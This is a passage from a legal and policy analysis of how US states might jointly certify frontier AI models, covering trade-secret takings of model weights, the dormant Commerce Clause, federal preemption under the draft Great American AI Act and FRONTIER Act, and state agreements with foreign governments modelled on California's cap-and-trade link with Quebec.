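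Private certifiers may claim that these duties bind only governments. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that a government could otherwise evade the Constitution by giving its powers to private corporations. Cato was writing about how the horseracing Authority chooses its directors, and the Fifth Circuit disagreed with it on that issue, but the same concern applies to hearings. Courts can treat a private body as part of the state when it exercises the state's power, though it is hard to predict how they will apply the tests. A state could avoid much of that uncertainty by requiring notice, reasons and a right of appeal in the certifier's statute.

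### Access to model weights and trade secrets

A certifier with legal authority to inspect model weights must still protect the developer's property. A model's weights are valuable largely because competitors do not have them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides, and the law allowed the agency to disclose some of that research and use it to assess competitors' products.

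The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the research. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the EPA might use and disclose companies' data. A company that then chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its pesticide could not claim a taking when the EPA used or disclosed the data as the law allowed. An AI statute should therefore say in advance who may see the weights, what they may do with them and what the certifier may publish.

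A state cannot take whatever it likes as a condition of selling a product, even if it warns developers in advance. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the growers' crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about information on the hazards of dangerous products. That description fits a developer's test results on biological weapons fairly well, but it does not fit a complete copy of the weights, which contains the product itself.

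A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them in the interest of public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit held that the scheme unconstitutionally took the companies' trade secrets. It would be much safer for an AI certifier to inspect the weights on the developer's own secure computers without taking a copy. This preserves the secrecy that makes the weights valuable and avoids creating another place from which they could be stolen.

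Each member state of a joint commission has its own public-records law, so a document that is confidential in California might be open to a records request in Illinois. The members would need to enact the same exemption for developers' confidential material, with penalties for officials who leaked it. They should still publish the certificate, the standard and the main reasons for the decision, since other states cannot judge a certifier whose work is entirely secret.

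### Two schemes under these rules

In the first scheme, as in Ball's proposal, a state licenses a private certifier whose certificate limits a developer's liability. In the second, California, New York and Illinois each prohibit the sale of frontier models without a certificate from their joint commission. The table applies the limits to both schemes. Its conclusions are inferences from cases outside AI.

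| Issue | Private certificate that limits liability | Commission certificate required for sale |
|---|---|---|
| State nondelegation rules | Probably satisfied if an agency approves the tests and can cancel certificates | Probably satisfied if each legislature sets the criteria and its statutes prevail over commission standards |
| Cost of a mistaken refusal | The developer can sell, but without the added protection in court | The developer loses three large markets until it wins an appeal |
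| Access to model weights | The developer agrees to it in return for legal protection | The developer must allow it in order to sell, so a takings claim is stronger |
| Value of congressional consent | None is needed if one state acts alone | Consent would protect the commission from challenges under state constitutions |

The private scheme would be most vulnerable if a certificate defeated an injured person's claim outright. That person would have taken no part in the certification and had no chance to show that the certifier had missed something. A rebuttable presumption is safer because the injured person can still bring evidence of carelessness.

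Legislatures have considerable freedom to change the law of injury claims, and a Michigan case supports the use of outside approvals. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the state's supreme court upheld a law that protected drug makers from liability if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug. The court found no unlawful delegation, because FDA approval had significance independent of the Michigan law. A private AI certificate created mainly to limit liability would have a weaker claim to independent significance, so the agency's control over the certifier would matter more. Other state constitutions may restrict legislatures more. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a general cap on damages for pain and suffering.

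The commission scheme has the advantage of leaving decisions to public officials, but its refusals have far greater consequences. Without congressional consent, the three states could require an official in each to confirm or reject the commission's decision within 30 days. Each state would then make its own final decision, and the developer could challenge a familiar agency in court. But California might admit a model that New York kept out, which would defeat much of the purpose of a joint certificate. If Congress consented to a compact that made the commission's decisions binding, the states could drop the separate confirmations.

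## The Commerce Clause and federal preemption

A joint certifier that satisfies the Compact Clause and every member state's constitution could still fail under federal law. Courts could find that its members burden interstate trade too heavily, which is forbidden even where Congress has not acted (the dormant Commerce Clause), or Congress could displace their laws by statute (preemption). The dormant Commerce Clause already applies to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. How far preemption will apply depends mainly on bills that Congress has not passed.

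### Equal treatment of outside companies

Courts almost always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over competitors from elsewhere, unless the state shows that the law serves a legitimate purpose it could not achieve by treating everyone alike. Frontier AI laws are easy to defend on this point because they cover developers according to revenue and the number of computing operations used in training, wherever the company is based. Most of the leading American developers also have their headquarters in California.

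States need to write rules about auditors more carefully. In *Dean Milk Co. v. City of Madison* (1951), Madison, Wisconsin, had banned the sale of milk as pasteurized unless a plant within five miles had processed it, supposedly so that city inspectors could check the plants. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban because Madison could have sent inspectors to more distant plants at the dairies' expense, or relied on competent inspections by others. A state that accepted AI audits only from local firms would probably lose for the same reason.

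To encourage other states to join, members of a commission might also want to recognize only auditors from member states. Mississippi similarly refused milk from any state that had not signed a reciprocal agreement to accept Mississippi's. In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Mississippi could insist on its own health standards but could not exclude wholesome milk just because Louisiana had declined to sign. An AI commission should therefore let auditors from non-member states qualify on the same terms as auditors from member states.

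### The pork case

Most disputes about frontier AI would involve laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Challengers often also argued that a state may not control commerce outside its borders, but the Supreme Court sharply narrowed that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

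California voters banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, but nearly all of it comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Pork producers, who did not claim that the law discriminated against out-of-state businesses, argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases behind it concerned laws designed to protect local interests, such as a Connecticut rule that tied brewers' prices there to their prices in neighbouring states. He saw no reason to cast doubt on the many ordinary state laws that affect conduct elsewhere.

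The producers also lost their *Pike* claim, by five votes to four, and the five disagreed on why. Four thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but she also thought a court could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health concerns. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue. Five justices therefore accepted that a condition on sales in one state could substantially burden interstate commerce.

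An AI developer would rely on that part of the decision. Barrett's objection to weighing a law's benefits against its burdens might also be weaker for AI, because courts have long compared a rule's safety benefits with its cost to business. The case could then go to trial, where the evidence might favor either side.

### One model, one national market

A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it throughout the country. Training a separate version for Illinois would be expensive, so any state's standard for training or securing the model becomes a national standard in practice. Texans would have to live with the choices of Illinois legislators they cannot vote out. The pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* made a similar argument, since cuts from one pig may be sold in many states, but they could have raised separate herds to meet California's standard.

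The developer could also rely on transport cases that *Ross* did not overrule. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not lawfully drive through both states without changing its equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule even though it treated all truckers equally. A developer would face much the same problem if one state required it to give auditors a copy of its model weights and another prohibited copies from leaving its own computers.

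The states would reply that they are setting conditions for sale in their own markets, as California did with pork. A developer that objects to an audit can decline to serve the state, and online companies already restrict services by location. The current laws also do not conflict as the mudguard rules did. They require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, an audit, and a developer can comply with all of them at once. An audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, while the incidents it is meant to prevent could kill more than 50 people.

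This reply is the better argument for the laws now in force, and the industry's best-known estimate does little to weaken it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. A court applying *Pike* would consider the cost of the particular law.

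A state would have a weaker case for regulating models that developers neither train nor sell there. *Ross* left in place the objection to laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit relied on that objection to uphold an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices, because the law reached sales between companies in other states. California can regulate a training run in San Francisco as local conduct, but Illinois has no such connection to it. Illinois's safest option would therefore be to require a certificate only for models offered to customers in Illinois.

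### How a joint certifier changes the claim

A joint certifier would remove much of the conflict between state rules and spare developers duplicate audits. This would make *Bibb* much less useful to a challenger.

However, the same arrangement would put more economic pressure on developers. A company might be willing to leave Illinois, but it could hardly leave California, New York and Illinois together. If ten more states joined, losing a certificate would be close to a national ban that Congress had never approved, and a court would probably count that as part of the burden on interstate commerce. The states could answer that each of them could have imposed the same condition alone and could still drop it. That answer would work better for a commission whose members can opt out than for a joint ban that no member can leave.

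Congress can authorize states to do what the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. The New England banking laws in *Northeast Bancorp* openly excluded companies based in New York and other states outside the region, but the Supreme Court upheld them because a federal statute let states decide which outside companies could buy their banks. In *Intake Water Co. v. Yellowstone River Compact Commission* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that a compact's restriction on exporting water could not violate the Commerce Clause because Congress had approved the compact, which made the restriction federal law.

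Courts require Congress to be unmistakably clear when it allows states to burden interstate commerce. If states seek consent to an AI compact, they should therefore ask Congress to say explicitly that members may refuse uncertified models even if this burdens interstate commerce. Otherwise, a developer could argue that Congress had approved the compact's commission but not its effect on trade.

### What an executive order can do

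Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt state law in several ways. Congress may expressly preempt certain state laws. A court may also infer that Congress meant to leave no room for states in a field, or find that a state law makes a federal law impossible to obey or obstructs its purpose. In each case the court needs a federal law to compare with the state's. Without a comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, a challenger has to find a conflict with a statute written for some other purpose.

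The President's policy preferences alone do not preempt state law. In *Medellín v. Texas*, President George W. Bush had told state courts in a memorandum to give effect to the international ruling on Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because no statute or treaty gave him power to impose that duty. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court also rejected the idea that federal officials' enforcement priorities could preempt state law.

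President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, uses lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, it directed the Attorney General to create a litigation task force solely to challenge those laws. The order names interference with interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal rules as possible grounds. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's funding that is not needed to build networks. A state could challenge that condition if Congress had not authorized it, but the threat might discourage a small state before any court ruled.

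The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its power over deceptive business practices might displace state laws that require AI models to change truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot do so by itself, though a court might still find that a state law conflicts with the statute behind it. The theory applies poorly to a law that requires an audit or an incident report without dictating the model's outputs.

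The executive branch's challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act ended without a ruling. The Act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than catastrophic risk, so it was not a frontier law. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued, but Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notices to the public. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute, so the task force had apparently won no decision against a frontier law by then.

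Pressure on legislators has had a clearer effect. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and plans to bring the proposal back, according to Keith. A multistate certifier needs several legislatures to act, so informal pressure like this could stop it long before a judge considered preemption.

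### The Great American AI Act draft

In July 2025 the Senate rejected a broad attempt at preemption, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that would preempt state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The two released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

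The Great American AI Act would have created a federal audit duty in return for limits on the states. Large frontier developers would have had to hire a federally licensed verifier within a year and again every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, could have ordered extra audits. States could not have passed, kept or enforced any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. That bar and the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

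*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as making leading state transparency and audit laws national standards. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze in a letter, predicting that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court. Their worry was reasonable, because many state laws affect both how a company builds a model and how it offers the model to the public.

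The same ambiguity could have helped a multistate certifier. The draft exempted state laws on activities after deployment, including the "implementation, distribution, offering, or use" of AI systems. States might have argued that requiring a certificate from anyone offering a model to their residents regulated the offering, not the development. A court might well have disagreed, because the developer would have needed to test and perhaps change the model before release. The draft would not have preempted voluntary certification or general laws such as negligence, in which a certificate could serve as evidence.

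The draft remained a proposal for discussion. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place auditing under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to keep an IVO continuously engaged. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. Developers in a lower tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

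Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The second area expressly includes any requirement to obtain certification or other approval in connection with releasing a model, so it would clearly cover a joint commission's compulsory certificate. Section 9 has no end date. The three-year freeze that Fiefia complained about to the December panel comes from the June draft.

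States could not escape the ban by presenting the certificate as a condition of sale. California tried something similar with slaughterhouses. Federal law barred states from adding to its slaughterhouse rules, so California banned the sale of meat from animals slaughtered in a way it disapproved of. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the sales ban, because otherwise any state could avoid the federal limit by regulating sales. A condition on sale would therefore be little help against Section 9, even though it saved California's pork law from the dormant Commerce Clause.

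The bill's effect on existing state laws is less clear. The word "new" could mean that states may keep duties they imposed before Congress acted. The June draft plainly covered existing laws by barring states from "continuing" them in effect, and the FRONTIER Act omits that language. But it bars states from enforcing covered laws as well as adopting them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court might give that summary some weight, but it would start with the text. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the laws it means to displace.

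The ban would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. Section 9 protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, while the compulsory federal audits apply only to the two higher tiers. A state could not require a smaller developer to undergo a catastrophic-risk audit, even though federal law would not require one either. Section 9 would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the first federal audits could be a year or more away, so developers might have no state or federal audit duties in the meantime.

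States would keep some useful powers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals from IVOs, sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and ask the Under Secretary to review excessive redactions. Several attorneys general could share one technical staff to read those reports, without certifying anything. A non-profit corporation founded by the states could also apply to become an IVO, because the bill lets any "person or entity" seek a licence. It would have to show independence from the AI industry, and its authority would come from the federal government rather than from the states.

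California's SB 813 would probably survive Section 9 because it places no obligation on developers. Section 9 would not expressly preempt the state's auditor registry under AB 1405 either, because the registry regulates auditors rather than developers. But California could not use the registry to keep a federally licensed IVO from doing its federal work. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a nonlawyer from handling patent applications when the federal Patent Office had approved him to do so.

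The FRONTIER Act also preserves state regulation of businesses that use AI, as long as the regulation imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A group of states might therefore require hospitals or electricity companies to use only models that a joint body had certified. Developers would object that this regulates them indirectly. They could cite *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), in which the Supreme Court found that federal limits on state emissions standards could cover local rules about which vehicles fleet operators could buy. The states would have the better textual argument, since the bill expressly protects rules for users, but a rule that covered most customers would be vulnerable to the developers' objection.

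### Emergency orders and the proposed federal floor

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would limit the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend a model to up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, with renewal only on new findings. It would also be the only means for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision responds to a real problem. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that in June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

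The exclusivity rule does not mention state officials, and emergency shutdown is not among the three areas that Section 9 bars states from regulating. The emergency power that California's Government Operations Agency has proposed might therefore survive in principle. A court could still block a particular order if it undermined the federal scheme, such as by stopping a model that the Secretary had investigated and decided to leave running. The safeguards in Section 8 suggest that Congress would want to weigh the danger against the harm a shutdown would cause, so the states' position would be uncertain.

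Trahan's outline of 19 November would be the biggest change for a joint certifier, because it would make Section 9 a floor and let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that the revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. For example, a commission's standard might require better security for model weights but less frequent audits than the federal standard. Congress could require each duty to be compared separately, which would let states keep the stricter security rule without weakening the federal audit requirement.

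The table compares what a multistate certifier could still do under each of the three versions. The entries are inferences from the wording, and the last column is based only on Trahan's outline.

| Function | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess developers that volunteer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Issue certificates as evidence in injury suits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
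| Compel audits or access to models | Barred for three years | Barred indefinitely, at least for new duties | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Require a certificate before release | Probably barred for three years | Barred indefinitely | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Order a model stopped | Possibly allowed after deployment | Not expressly barred, but may conflict with federal orders | Unclear |

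As of early December, the House had not voted on H.R. 9925. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate, short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed. A federal floor that protects California's laws would therefore need considerable Republican support.

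### Blueprints and the governors' principles

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI regulation, says each of the three leading developers has recently published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI had already asked for preemption in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which proposed relief from state laws for developers that worked voluntarily with a federal body. This proposal would leave a multistate certifier with little authority over any company that chose federal testing, however demanding the federal tests were.

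More modestly, OpenAI suggested to Governor Newsom in August 2025 that California could treat a developer as meeting the state's rules if the company had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A joint certifier could coexist with that approach, because each state would decide which outside commitments to accept and could stop accepting any that proved inadequate. But signing an agreement proves much less than passing an audit.

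ARI's own conditions are stricter for developers but not necessarily more favorable to a multistate certifier. ARI wants binding government standards, testing before release and independent compliance checks. Under its proposal, the federal government would do the checks at first, because no mature market of private assurers exists, and later approve private firms to do them. If Congress enacted all this, ARI would accept narrow preemption, which could cover "model-level catastrophic-risk testing, certification, evaluator accreditation" and related reporting. Those are the main functions that states would give a joint commission.

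ARI would leave states free to act until Congress had both enacted and implemented a strong framework. A joint certifier could operate in the meantime, and Congress could draw on its methods and staff. Once the federal framework was in place, the joint certifier might still certify for purposes outside the federal function, such as protecting consumers. ARI also opposes any federal safe harbour or presumption against liability, so a jury could still consider a joint certifier's critical report even if the developer had passed the federal test. ARI's approach seems a better basis for preemption than the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because state audit duties would stay in force until federal ones were working.

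The National Governors Association divides the work somewhat differently in principles it published on 22 November, which came from a bipartisan council led by Wes Moore of Maryland, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Governors want federal AI rules that leave states room to protect residents*, the federal government would address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use the technology. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and urge Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

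Taken literally, that division would leave the federal government to certify frontier models for the most part, since their most serious dangers cross state lines. A multistate body would have more room to certify how hospitals, schools and public agencies use AI. But the governors also want a say in national standards and an end to duplicated rules, and a joint state body could help with both. For example, Congress could let it appoint some of the experts who advise on federal licences for IVOs.

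## Agreements between US states and foreign governments

California could partner with foreign governments as well as other states. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests frontier models, the European Union has binding rules for their developers, and California has shared a carbon market with the Canadian province of Quebec since 2014. State frontier laws and international approaches share core priorities, as CSIS notes, so regulators on both sides would ask developers for similar evidence. They would also find each other's results useful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its release.

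### Treaties and lesser agreements

The first clause of Article I, section 10 of the Constitution bars states from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive that ban. The third clause, the Compact Clause, allows a state to make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. A state therefore has to know whether its arrangement with a foreign government is a treaty or a lesser agreement.

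The Constitution does not define "treaty" or "agreement." In *Virginia v. Tennessee*, the Supreme Court drew on Justice Joseph Story's 1833 commentaries, which described treaties as political in character and gave examples including military alliances, arrangements for mutual government, transfers of sovereignty and grants of general commercial privileges. An agreement to compare test results for AI models is far from any of these. A permanent regulator through which California and the United Kingdom jointly governed both their markets would come much closer to mutual government, and Congress's consent could not make it lawful.

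### The fugitive from Quebec

The Supreme Court's main discussion of state agreements with foreign powers that fall short of treaties is in *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840). George Holmes was in Vermont when authorities in Quebec charged him with murder. The United States had no extradition treaty with Britain in force, but Vermont's governor ordered a sheriff to hand Holmes over to Canadian authorities. Holmes argued that a state had no power to do this.

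Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed with him. Taney thought the framers had used "agreement" broadly enough to cover an informal understanding about a single prisoner, because they wanted to keep foreign governments from dealing with the states separately. But only three other justices joined him, so the Court split evenly and dismissed the case without a binding ruling. Vermont's own supreme court then released Holmes.

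Under Taney's reading, even an informal agreement between California and a British minister might need congressional approval. The Court later adopted a much more lenient test for agreements between states, based on whether they threaten federal supremacy. It has never expressly applied that test to an agreement with a foreign government. In *U.S. Steel*, it did say that Taney's opinion was "not inconsistent" with the test, presumably because only the national government has the power to surrender a fugitive to a foreign country.

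Lower courts have applied the interstate test to agreements with foreign governments. North Dakota's supreme court used it in 1917 for a drainage agreement with Manitoba, and a California appeals court did so in 1989 for a programme that returned unaccompanied minors to Mexico. The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft IV, suggested in 2001 that the Supreme Court would probably do the same. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec* says most experts agree, and warns that a stricter rule could put hundreds of existing cross-border agreements in doubt.

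The Compact Clause uses one phrase to cover agreements "with another State, or with a foreign Power", which supports applying the same test to both. However, the federal government shares power over most domestic subjects with the states but claims foreign relations for itself, so a court applying that test could more easily find that a foreign agreement interferes with federal supremacy.

### United States v. California

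The fullest modern treatment of such agreements comes from two rulings by Judge William Shubb. He issued the first, *Memorandum and Order* (2020), in March 2020 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The case concerned cap-and-trade, a system in which a regulator limits total greenhouse gas emissions and issues allowances for each ton. Companies surrender allowances to cover what they emit and can buy more from one another.

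California and Quebec designed separate programmes and then linked them, so companies in either place could use allowances issued by the other government. Before the programmes could be linked, California law required the Governor to make four findings about Quebec, including that its requirements were at least as strict as California's. The two governments held 21 joint auctions over six years, from which California received about $12 billion.

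Western Climate Initiative, Inc. (WCI), a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware, ran the auctions and the computer system that tracked allowances. Each participating government appointed two voting and two non-voting directors. The corporation worked under contract for a fee, and California law expressly denied it authority to make policy. WCI had no role in enforcement or in deciding whether one government would accept another's allowances.

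Ontario joined in January 2018, but a newly elected government cancelled its programme that summer without notifying its partners. California continued to accept the allowances Ontario had issued. The Trump administration sued California officials and WCI in October 2019, making four claims.

The administration first argued that the agreement was a forbidden treaty because it merged the laws of two jurisdictions in an important area of commerce. Shubb disagreed because the two programmes had different targets and rules, each could run without the other, and California had changed its regulations more than five times without consulting Quebec. He found no mutual government or transfer of sovereignty, and he considered the trading rights too limited to be general commercial privileges. The administration also quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that a state "cannot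 negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India". Shubb called this a stray comment in a case that had nothing to do with the Treaty Clause.

Shubb then rejected the Compact Clause claim under the interstate test. He found that California already had the power to regulate pollution, had given no sovereign power to WCI, and could leave the agreement. The last point was difficult because the agreement said that only the written consent of all parties could terminate it. Shubb gave more weight to California's freedom to change its own law, relying on a provision that preserved each government's right to repeal its own programme and on Ontario's sudden departure.

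The third claim, that California had intruded on federal control of foreign affairs, failed in July 2020. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Dismisses Federal Challenge to California’s Cap-and-Trade Linkage to Quebec Program* (2020) reports that the administration had by then withdrawn the fourth claim, under the Foreign Commerce Clause, which limits the burdens states may place on foreign trade. The administration appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so the Ninth Circuit never ruled. Shubb's reasoning is careful, but no other court has to follow it, and a future administration could bring the same claims against an AI agreement.

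### From carbon allowances to AI test reports

Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit* (2020) emphasizes that California kept full authority over its cap-and-trade programme, could amend it alone and could withdraw from the agreement at any time. The agreement merely gave California companies another way to comply with the state's rules. States could structure an AI agreement the same way.

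Suppose California has made independent testing compulsory, as its Government Operations Agency proposed in November. The British institute tests a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and sends the developer a report. California's statute lets its agency accept foreign reports whose methods are at least as demanding as its own, and the agency accepts this one. The developer still needs a Californian test for biological risks, which the British report did not cover. Either government can stop accepting the other's reports if their quality falls. A non-profit similar to WCI could run the secure computers that store both governments' results, but it would not judge any model.

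The table compares this arrangement with a weaker and a stronger one. Its entries are inferences from the emissions case and the interstate cases.

| Arrangement with the United Kingdom | Ban on treaties | Congressional consent |
|---|---|---|
| Officials share test methods and staff under a non-binding memorandum | Does not apply | Unnecessary |
| Each government may accept the other's test reports and can stop at any time | Very unlikely to apply | Probably unnecessary |
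| A joint certifier can bar a model from both markets, and neither government may leave alone | Serious risk | Necessary if the agreement is not a treaty |

The middle arrangement works only if California has a testing requirement that the British report can satisfy. Quebec's allowances likewise had value in California only because California companies had to surrender allowances. California has no testing requirement yet, so an agreement today could do little more than supply evidence to the state and its auditors.

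An agreement between California and a Canadian province would be closest to the precedent, though the province might have no testing body of its own. The United Kingdom has one, but its government conducts foreign relations with Washington, so an agreement with it could more easily become a diplomatic issue. An agreement with the European Union would raise the same difficulty, and California would also have to deal with the EU institutions that have power over frontier developers.

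### Foreign-affairs preemption

Courts can still strike down an agreement that satisfies both clauses if it interferes with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs. The Supreme Court has struck down state laws on this ground even when they involved no agreement, and three cases show how far this limit extends.

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), an Oregon law prevented people in East Germany from inheriting property in the state unless their government met certain conditions, including not confiscating the inheritance. Applying the law required Oregon's judges to decide how far they trusted communist governments. The Supreme Court struck down the law as applied, even though the federal government had said it saw no undue interference with foreign relations in that case. A court can therefore strike down a state law that contradicts no federal policy.

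In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), a state law conflicted directly with a federal statute. Massachusetts had barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the President control over them. The Court held that the state law obstructed the federal scheme by leaving the President with less of the American economy to bargain with.

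*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The President had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The agreements did not expressly displace state law, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law conflicted with the policy behind them. This is the most worrying of the three cases for a state AI law, because California had only demanded information from companies doing business in the state.

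Shubb applied all three in the second *Memorandum and Order* (2020) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The administration argued that the link with Quebec undermined the President's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal. Shubb held that an intention to negotiate was not yet a policy with which a state law could conflict. A state law could conflict with a treaty, a statute or an express executive policy.

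The judge then asked whether California had acted outside a state's traditional responsibilities and intruded on federal power. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, the federal government had to prove both. It succeeded on the first, because California's climate statute had the stated aim of encouraging other countries to act and the state had helped create an international market. That part of the ruling seems harsh, since the programme's legal duties fell on companies in California. But legislators who state global aims in a bill's opening findings risk a similar ruling.

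The federal government lost because it did not prove that California's carbon market intruded on foreign affairs. In *Crosby*, allies had protested, Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization, and federal officials had consistently described the harm to their diplomacy. Shubb found no comparable evidence about the carbon market. Federal officials had called California's programme complementary to national policy as recently as 2014. Shubb also noted that states and Canadian provinces had more than 400 agreements with one another.

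### Accepting a foreign certificate against federal wishes

The Trump administration has objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticized governments that were tightening their rules on US firms, and a presidential memorandum that month threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. That policy could still be in place if California decides to accept a European certificate as proof that a model meets the state's own safety rule.

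If the certificate is optional, California has the better case. A developer that dislikes European regulators can use an auditor in California, so the state's law does not force anyone to submit to foreign regulation. A speech is weak evidence of a policy that could displace state law. The memorandum is more formal, but it addresses the burdens that foreign governments impose on American companies. California would be setting a safety condition for its own market, which is a traditional state responsibility.

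If California accepted only the European certificate, a foreign regulator could keep an American model out of the state by refusing to certify it. Federal officials could then fairly complain that California had strengthened the European Union's position in a trade dispute with the United States. The rule would also be open to challenge under the state constitution as an improper delegation of legislative power.

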